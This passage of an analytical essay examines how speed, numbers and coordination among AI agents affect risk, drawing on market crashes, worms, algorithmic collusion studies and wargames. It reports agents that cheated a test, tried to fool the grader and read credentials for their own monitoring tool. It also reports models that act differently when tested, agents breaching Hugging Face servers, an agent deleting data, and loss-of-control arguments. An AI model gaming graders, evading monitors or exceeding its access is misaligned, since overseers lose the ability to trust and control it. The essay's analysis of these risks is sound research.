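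The formula doesn't measure how long a crisis lasts, because the model has a single round and doesn't represent time. Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that days or weeks could shrink to minutes or hours is their own judgement, though a reasonable one given how fast prices fell in 2010. They also argue that firms will trust AI too much. Because it performs well on ordinary days, firms give it larger decisions, but each crisis differs from those in its training data, so it may be least reliable when the decision matters most. They don't compare AI with human traders, who have also handled past crises badly.

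### What the authorities could change

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how well the authorities engage with AI. The authorities are not players in the model, so this conclusion comes from the policy discussion that follows it. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to build or obtain their own AI systems, keep a register of the AI that firms use for critical work, and connect directly to those firms' systems. A regulator could then query many firms' AI systems about how they would react to a measure, feed the combined answers back, and repeat until the answers stopped changing.

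One proposal for an emergency is an automatic liquidity facility, in which the central bank promises to supply money once prices fall by a set amount, without anyone deciding at the time. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, which may take too long. The promise alone could also discourage a run, because agents have less to gain from one when the central bank has committed to stepping in.

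The model can be extended to include the facility. If the facility covers half of what a trader loses by staying through a crisis, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold in a market made up only of agents drops from 0.5 to 0.33. That is close to the threshold for a market of slow human traders. Like other guarantees, the facility has drawbacks, because firms that expect a rescue take bigger risks, and if the bad news is real, the central bank pays for assets that have lost value.

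### Speculators that learn to cooperate

Danielsson and Uthemann's agents harm the market by pulling out of it, but other research suggests that agents could also harm it while making steady profits. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which learning programs played the speculators, who receive information about an asset's value and decide how much to trade on it. The other participants were a market maker, long-term investors who ignore this information, and traders whose orders are random.

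The programs used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the payoff from every possible action in every situation, and it adjusts an estimate after each result. If the estimate is 100, the actual result is 50 and the program gives new experience a weight of 10%, the estimate becomes 95. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and it does this less often as it learns.

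Speculators who trade heavily on the same information move the price and reduce each other's profits. A cartel would hold back and earn more. The programs learned to do the same, though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. When there was little random trading, they learned that if one of them traded too aggressively, the price would pass a trigger point and the others would trade aggressively in response, wiping out the gain. When there was a lot of random trading, a few bad early results led them to avoid aggressive trading permanently, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, they competed. Where they colluded, the market became less liquid and its prices carried less information.

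A second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gave the programs the ability to plan ahead. Its market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who lack the means to correct a wrong price fully. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $110. The AI speculators buy together and drive it to $120, the feedback investors follow, and the speculators sell to them as the price comes back down.

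Human speculators would struggle to keep up such a scheme without an explicit agreement. Once the bubble is large, each of them gains by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing anyone who abandons the scheme. In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by learning rules based on price triggers. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created and exploited bubbles, and the market became much more fragile.

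How far this carries over to real markets is open to dispute. Goldstein argues that AI experiments avoid a weakness of experiments on people, who may behave differently outside the laboratory, because the programs can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. That is true of programs that are only tables of numbers, but less certain for language models, since Breeden's speech cites evidence that some behave differently in testing. The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one, where rivals change their strategies, mistakes made while learning cost real money, and a fund with plenty of cash might bet against the bubble.

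In another experiment, AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Q-learning investors withdrew too much when the fund risked default, while investors based on language models held more varied beliefs and coordinated less well. Agents built on language models may therefore be harder to predict and worse at forming a tacit cartel than the programs Dou and Goldstein studied.

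Regulators would find it hard to act even if they noticed the collusion, because these programs neither communicated nor intended to collude. Goldstein explains that regulators look for evidence of communication or intent because people seldom collude without either.

### Why AI might make markets steadier

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce ordinary daily volatility while making rare extreme events worse. The calmer days are a benefit. In their model, better information stops traders from joining a run when the system is sound, so there are fewer false alarms that could set off a panic. Older trading programs generally improve liquidity in normal conditions, though they struggle when a shock hits many assets at once.

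AI agents might also help in a crash. In the 2010 crash, buyers disappeared after many firms paused their trading programs. An agent that could read the news, find nothing to justify the fall and keep buying would have made money and steadied prices. Individual shares kept falling for minutes, so a few seconds per decision would have been fast enough. This is conjecture, because nobody has watched AI agents trade through a crash, and their owners might switch them off as firms did with their programs in 2010.

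Investors' welfare matters as well as market stability. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) modelled a market in which a Q-learning program trades with rational investors. When the investors had strong reasons to pass risk to others, the program made them better off on average, even though it made prices more volatile.

Calm markets can also make a later fall in prices worse. Lenders ask traders for a deposit, called margin, to cover possible losses. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that if an AI system sets margins too low, it encourages risky positions while understating the risk. That mistake would be easy to make during a long quiet period, and the resulting debts would force more selling when prices fell.

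### What would set off the switch

Breeden's example is a meltdown caused by faulty AI models. A switch reserved for that case would require somebody to establish the cause while prices were falling, and the official account of the 2010 flash crash took almost five months. A switch triggered by price would need no diagnosis, but it would be a circuit breaker like those American exchanges already have. It would stop human traders along with the agents, and it would do nothing about collusion that raises trading costs without moving prices sharply.

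To stop only the agents, regulators would first have to tell agents' orders from those of ordinary programs, and a label that only marks an order as automated doesn't do that. Stopping them could also make a fall in prices worse. Suppose 1,000 shares are for sale, 600 of them by agents, and there are offers to buy 900, 700 of them from agents. Then 90% of the shares can be sold. With the agents switched off, 400 shares are for sale and there are offers for 200, so only half can be sold. The switch would help only if the agents were selling much more than they were buying, so its operator would need to check that before using it.

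### Who would hold it

Exchanges are the obvious candidates to operate a kill switch. An exchange can refuse all orders without the agents' cooperation and without knowing which computers they run on. OpenAI, by contrast, needed days to find and stop every running version of the model behind the attack on Hugging Face. But an exchange controls only its own market. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises the stock exchanges, so the Bank of England could not order a halt by itself.

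Whoever held the switch would have little time to decide, and a mistake would be serious. Halting a healthy market stops people from selling when they need to, and waiting too long makes the halt useless. Knight Capital's technicians faced a smaller version of this choice and kept looking for the fault instead of shutting the system down. An automatic trigger removes the hesitation, and a person could still decide when to reopen the market, which is less urgent.

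### The rush to sell before a halt

Traders who can see a halt coming may hurry to sell before it. Suppose a share has fallen from $100 to $94, and a halt will begin at $93. A trader thinks that after the halt the price is equally likely to be $100 or $85, an average of $92.50, so she sells now at $94. If she thought recovery had a 70% chance, the average would be $95.50 and she would wait. A firm that would go bankrupt at $85 might sell in either case. If hundreds of agents share a model and a data feed, they may all reach the same decision at the same moment.

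China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016, before anyone traded with agents of today's kind, and suspended it after four trading days. The rule paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the index hit the first limit within half an hour of opening, then reached the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Investors were also worried about China's economy and currency that week, so nobody can say how much of the selling came from investors rushing to sell before the market closed. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, whereas the American ones are six or seven points apart.

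Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could defeat rules like these by anticipating how regulators will respond and working around the halt. They do not test this claim, and their own model suggests that limiting the speed of selling could be a partial answer. Agents raise the threshold for a crisis because they can escape more easily than people, so slowing their escape lowers it again. If a speed limit cut an agent's chance of getting out in time to 0.6, the same as a person's, the threshold in the earlier example would return from 0.5 to 0.3. Unlike a complete halt, a speed limit gives traders no deadline to beat, though it would also slow agents that were trying to buy.

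### Agents in other markets

A halt in one place may move the selling elsewhere. In 2010 orders left the New York Stock Exchange for rivals that were still trading. Danielsson and Uthemann note that high-frequency programs usually work within one security or a closely related pair, while an AI system can pursue one objective across many kinds of asset. If London halted share trading, such an agent could sell a currency, government bonds or stock-index futures in Chicago. Many bonds trade directly between dealers and customers, so there is no central exchange to close.

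The French episode in the Bank's November report shows that positions already stretch across borders, with many hedge funds following similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Little of the stress spread beyond France, so forced selling in one market doesn't always affect others. Even so, a switch that covered the whole market would need regulators in several countries to act together within minutes. Breeden called for international cooperation on AI through bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, but these bodies take months to write standards and have no power to stop a trade.

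A limit inside each firm works across borders because it can cap what the firm's agents buy and sell in every market at once. It would have saved Knight Capital, but it can't prevent a sell-off by many firms that each stay within their limits. Two hundred firms with limits of $50 million each could together sell $10 billion, more than twice what the mutual fund company set out to sell in May 2010. To anticipate that, a regulator would need to know all 200 firms' positions at the same moment, which is the best argument for the direct links to firms' systems that Danielsson and Uthemann propose.

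## Where the comparison with market crashes and worms fails

The table compares the main cases on the four questions. Trading by AI agents has no row because nobody has yet traced a market crash to it.

| Case | How long people had | How many actors, and how alike | What stopped it | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 13½ minutes from the start of the fund's sale to the pause | One selling program, 16 high-frequency accounts and thousands of other traders with different methods | An automatic five-second pause in futures, though shares fell for longer | Exchanges cancelled 20,000 extreme trades and let the rest stand |
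| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes, after 90 minutes of unread warnings | One faulty program, on one server and then on eight | Knight's staff, after a failed repair | Hardly, since most of the trades stood |
| PocketOS, 2026 | None once the agent had sent its request | One agent | Nothing, since one request did the damage | Yes, from backups kept elsewhere |
| Slammer, 2003 | Six months to install a patch, then ten minutes | At least 75,000 identical copies | It ran short of victims, and filters followed within an hour | Mostly, by restarting and patching |
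| WannaCry, 2017 | Months to install a patch, then hours | Identical copies | A researcher who registered a web address | Not for files it had already encrypted |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Two to six hours while Claude emptied a database | Many instances of one model, under a few people | Anthropic, which closed the accounts over ten days | Nobody could take back the stolen data |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 14 days from the June alert to the first command, then 13 hours | About 700 agents, 95% of them on one model | Hugging Face, which cut off their access | Partly, with new credentials and rebuilt servers |
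| Laboratory network, 2026 | Four rounds, or about 13 minutes at ten seconds a step | 256 agents on one model | The experiment ended | There was no real harm |

### Agents are slow by the standards of older programs

A computer infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 messages a second, and Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. The actions that Hugging Face recovered, across all the agents, were 22 seconds apart. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Over the 46 hours they were inside, that is one new server every 67 minutes on average, whereas Slammer infected some 67,500 computers in ten minutes. People who compare AI agents to worms or trading programs therefore underestimate the time available to stop them, and Hutchins's objection to talk of machine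 speed is sound to that extent.

Counting actions per second also understates what agents can do with each action. Slammer needed about 57,000 attempts to find a victim because it chose addresses at random and did not adjust after failures. Hugging Face's records contain about 430 actions for each server the agents reached. The comparison is rough, since the records are incomplete and many actions had other purposes, but a slow attacker that uses the result of each step to choose the next needs far fewer steps.

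More time helped people less than one might expect. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and OpenAI's had two weeks after the June alert, but neither group stopped the process in that time. However, the table contains only failures and experiments. When somebody stops a faulty process early, there is usually no official inquiry or newspaper story, so these cases can't show how often a longer window is enough.

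### Nobody can pause the internet

The pause of 6 May 2010 worked because one exchange saw every order in the E-mini, knew who had placed it and could refuse to execute it. In July 2026 no single company had all of this knowledge and power. Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't know whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI, which could switch the agents off, didn't know what they had done.

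*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is likely to happen again. The company that trains a model knows its weaknesses but not the jobs customers will give it, while the companies that adapt and deploy the model know the job but may not know the weaknesses. Regulation usually assumes that whoever is responsible for a risk understands and controls it.

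Reed and colleagues also doubt that regulators can learn from agents' mistakes as the SEC learned from the Flash Crash. Agents vary their actions, so one breach is a poor guide to whether the same agent would commit another. Their view seems too pessimistic when many copies run at once. OpenAI's agents gathered overwhelmingly around tasks they could not solve, and a pattern that strong is enough to base a rule on.

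The few companies that run the leading models can partly act like an exchange, because they can cut off any copy they run, as Anthropic did when it closed the spies' accounts. They lose that power when a model's weights are public. Reed and colleagues count dependence on these companies as a danger, since a fault at one could reach all its customers.

Reversing the harm is also harder outside a market, because stolen data, unlike an unsettled trade, has already moved by the time anybody notices.

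### Copies that fail together, and copies that cooperate

Military analysts were worrying about large numbers of identical machines well before AI agents existed. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. His CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* points out that different people in the same situation make different mistakes. Thousands of soldiers would hardly ever all make the same error at once, but thousands of identical weapons could.

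Scharre's example is the Patriot, an American air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The operator trusted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. The next day another Patriot locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed its radar. Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in that campaign brought down friendly aircraft. He thinks a version that nobody could halt might have shot down many more, because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss would have come up again.

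Copies of one model are more alike than people are, but people are less varied than Scharre's argument suggests, and they can also fail together. Reed and colleagues go further than he does and wrongly claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. In May 2010 many trading firms paused their programs within minutes of each other without any agreement, because each had sensibly set a similar limit. Bank runs also happen without a plan.

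Market crashes and worms are a poor guide to what copies can do when they cooperate. Trading programs compete, and Slammer's copies slowed each other down by filling the same connections. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that 10,000 drones each looking for its own target are very different from 10,000 that work together. A coordinated swarm could attack from several directions at once and repair its own communications.

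OpenAI's agents kept cooperating for days after they had found a way to cheat, to try to fool the grader too. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, compares them to students who steal the answers to an exam and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she says relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

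Cotra's argument shows how these agents differ from worms, which have no motive that remains after a patch. She therefore wants common standards for training models that aren't inclined to cheat. Cooperation does have a disadvantage for the agents because it leaves evidence. They had to write to each other, and investigators could read the messages.

### Defenders gain speed too

The comparison with worms and crashes also leaves out the help AI now gives defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used AI agents to reconstruct the attack within hours. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses on its public products, and concludes that those safeguards would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

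AI shortens some stages of a response much more than others. Suppose a company needs 4 hours to detect an intrusion, 8 to understand it, 12 to decide what to do and 24 to repair the damage, or 48 hours in all. If AI makes detection and understanding ten times as fast, the total falls to about 37 hours. If an attacker's entire 48-hour job becomes ten times as fast, it takes less than five. Companies have to check that a repair won't break something else, whereas attackers don't need anyone's permission to change a system.

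### The argument from loss of control through speed

Some researchers think that speed could cost humanity control of its future, and not only of a particular process. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the reasoning in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki page from 2024. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future. The argument has four premises:

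1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be a bad one by human standards.

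Grace and her co-authors compare the problem to a car's stopping distance. A driver who is going 30 metres a second and needs one second to react travels 30 metres before she touches the brake, however good the brakes are.

"Speed" has several meanings in this argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, developers may produce new AI systems faster than they produced earlier technologies, AI may speed up the invention of other things such as weapons, and society may change faster as a result. The cases in the table are evidence about how fast AI systems act. They provide very little evidence about the pace of invention or social change, so they can't settle whether AI will bring rapid change in general. The page lists the doubt that AI will speed up progress much more than other kinds of technology have.

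Slammer supports the claim that people need time to stay in control, since nobody could have organised a response within ten minutes. But people can also decide beforehand. Staff at the Chicago exchange had set the limits of its automatic pause before the crash, and that decision took effect within the second it was needed. Time alone isn't enough either, as OpenAI's two weeks show.

For short periods, people already have almost no part in events. Nobody can intervene in a stock crash that lasts half a second, and nobody could have approved the PaperCut break-ins one by one. But people wrote the trading programs, chose to launch the attack, and dealt with the consequences. Humanity would lose control of the future only if it were shut out before and after such events as well as during them, and none of these cases comes close.

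The cases give least support to the claim that a future without human involvement would be bad. Markets have run for years too fast for people to take part, and have survived thousands of tiny crashes. But people wrote the rules for those markets and could rewrite them, so they don't show what would happen if nobody could change the rules.

Grace and her co-authors list objections to their own argument. One is that deliberate steering may not play a large part in whether civilisations survive. WannaCry gives this some small-scale support, because Hutchins halted the encryption without knowing it. But deliberate decisions, including OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after an alert, mattered a great deal in most of the other cases. Another objection is that AI will also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. Hugging Face's reading of its logs supports this, but the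 weeks that companies take to install patches are evidence against it.

They also accept that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. These cases can't meet it, because the losses were money, data, the use of computers and, in the case of WannaCry, some disruption to hospitals. Those losses were serious, but none threatened a whole society.

The most serious objection to the argument is that it seems to apply to many technologies. It would have applied just as well to worms in 2003 and trading programs in 2010, and people adapted to both without losing control of anything larger. Speed therefore doesn't explain why AI agents should be more worrying. The best candidate explanation is the agents' ability to adapt, which the argument leaves out.

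One version of the argument holds up better than the rest against these objections. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worried in 2021 that there might be little time between the first serious warnings and the arrival of highly capable agents, leaving researchers and governments less chance to act on what they learned from the warnings. Circuit breakers can't help people learn faster between events. American regulators needed five years and several bad days to learn how a pause in a single stock can go wrong, and that market's basic technology was changing slowly compared with AI.

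### Flash war

The lack of an exchange that can call a halt matters most in war. Scharre warned in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict before leaders can act. Reacting faster is an advantage, so each side has a reason to let its machines fire without waiting for a person, and may feel forced to if the other side does. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster.

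Rival armies' autonomous weapons would meet for the first time in a real crisis. Armies keep their programs secret, so neither side can test how its own will react to the other's, and each side may try to deceive or hack the other's. One machine might mistake a patrol for an attack and fire, and the other side's machines might return fire within seconds. People may have died by the time leaders learn of it, and a government under public pressure may find it hard to back down. In a stock market somebody could pause trading, but as Scharre writes in his report for CNAS, war has no arbiter who can pause the fighting.

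Scharre uses an incident from September 1983 to show what a person can add. A new Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

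Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, replied that today's language models can reason about what is at stake and might also find an attack of only five missiles odd. She may be right, since an AI agent is much less rigid than the systems of 1983. But another officer might not have shared Petrov's doubts and might have acted differently. If copies of one model assessed every alarm, they would tend to make the same judgment, whether right or wrong.

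Scharre would rather keep a person between one shot and the next, as a kind of circuit breaker. The American C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, finds and tracks targets by itself and avoids the area around friendly aircraft. But a person must press a button before it fires on each target, so one mistake doesn't lead straight to the next. This works only if the person understands what the machine is about to do. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an operator brought a battery to readiness, not knowing or not remembering that it was set to fire automatically. It fired at once and hit an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

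Scharre thinks that war at such speeds may be several decades away, mainly because armies are slow to change how they fight. He also told 80,000 Hours that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars. Distance limits the danger as well. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive however fast the computers are, so leaders have that time to decide how to respond unless they choose to give it up. Flash war is more plausible where weapons arrive almost at once, as in cyberattacks or close-range drone fights.

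#### Wargames as evidence

RAND, an American research institute, explored the question in a wargame published in 2020. Yuna Wong, who led the work, describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the conflict escalated until people were dying, and Wong says it was "a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players didn't expect and couldn't manage.

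RAND's full report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To show the other side they were serious, the players also changed how much their systems could do without them. People may therefore give up control as a threat, and not only to act faster. The report adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

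This is weak evidence about real wars. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends further games. A wargame can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how likely the danger is, because it depends on people's ideas of how machines would behave. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to play the same crisis many times with faster and slower machines.

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue in *Algorithmic Stability* that nobody has properly tested the claims about flash wars, and that better information from AI might reduce tension. In 2023 they ran a game in which 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, responded to a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. One randomly assigned group knew how advanced the rival's AI was, and the other did not. There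 was no statistically significant difference in how the two groups first responded. More than 60% of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and nobody relied on military force alone.

The result doesn't refute Scharre, because the experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how fast events happened. The players had time to talk before they chose. The researchers also scripted the rival's moves, so one machine could not set off another, which is how a flash war would start. With only about 15 players in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, roughly 50% of one group making a given choice against more than 90% of another.

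More recent games have used AI models as players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border dispute between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. The two sides twice found a way out of the crisis, even after one of them acquired new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations.

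League and Dawson suspect that the goals people set for the models cause more of the escalation than the models' own tendencies, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't yet tell. If they are right, leaders could reduce the danger by choosing those goals carefully, long before a crisis. They warn that every instance of a model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times gives a precise answer that may still be wrong.

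### A difference of degree or of kind

Speed alone doesn't make a risk new in kind, because safeguards set in advance can contain it. Flash war is the strongest candidate for an exception. A safeguard may exist there, but neither side wants to slow its own weapons when its enemy might not do the same. The obstacle is rivalry, though, and each army can still limit its own weapons, as the Americans did with C-RAM. Harm done in a single step, like the deletion at PocketOS, leaves no time to respond, but narrower permissions or a built-in delay would have prevented that deletion.

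In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) distinguishes a sudden loss of control, in which one highly capable AI takes over quickly, from a gradual one, in which small disruptions weaken a system until a single event brings it down. Chin treats the 2010 crash as a precedent for the gradual kind, because the market fell in minutes but had taken years to move to automated trading. On this reading, most of the time to act had passed before the afternoon of 6 May.

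Chin's reading helps to explain why people who have an off switch often don't use it. Disconnecting Knight's router would have cut off its customers, and halting AI traders in a crash could remove buyers as well as sellers. The more an organisation depends on an automatic system, the more it loses by stopping it, so a safeguard can work and still be too damaging to use.

The history of the markets since 2010 is the main evidence against applying this reading to speed in general. Prices recovered from the crash within half an hour, and regulators tightened the rules without banning fast trading. People could still govern the markets even after those markets had come to depend on trading programs. Chin accepts that the crash killed no one and took away no human autonomy, and offers it only as an analogy.

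Large numbers alone are also an old danger. The Slammer worm had at least 75,000 identical copies, far more than the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Scharre makes the best argument that the danger is new, which is that a large group of identical machines lacks the variety that protects a large group of people. But engineers already know this problem as common-mode failure, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to be independent. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. The obvious precaution was to put some of them on higher ground. For AI agents, the equivalent precautions are to use different models, separate their networks and cap the number that run at once.

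The claim is much stronger when speed and number are combined with the ability to adapt. Until recently, few attackers had all three. A worm had thousands of copies but a fixed set of methods, while skilled people could improvise but were few and expensive. The agents at Hugging Face could improvise, and there were 700 of them. The designer of a safeguard has to guess what it will face, and agents that share their discoveries can try thousands of ways around it. They can also target the safeguard itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they read the credentials for the tool that monitored them. A RAND study for the US Air Force reached a similar conclusion about military technologies. It found that deterrence seldom fails mainly because of a single technology, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together make old dangers worse.

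However, in each real case so far, a safeguard that would have worked was available. In a blog post on the Hugging Face incident, Dubach stresses that people had chosen the tools, permissions, network paths and monitoring that shaped what the agents could do. In a test environment with no outside connection, the number of methods the agents tried would not have mattered. Cotra's warning about a losing battle applies most to environments that stay connected and depend on software to filter what passes through.

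However, only those who control agents can cut them off, and doing so makes the agents less useful. Everyone else has to protect their own systems, and an attacker that can adapt needs to find only one badly protected system. The worm that researchers built in Toronto comes closest to a new kind of risk, because it could adapt and no company could have switched it off. It was slow enough for people to stop, but it used a small model from 2025. If a worm with a later model could cross the internet in an hour, patches and human responses would come too late, and only networks that their owners had already separated would be safe.
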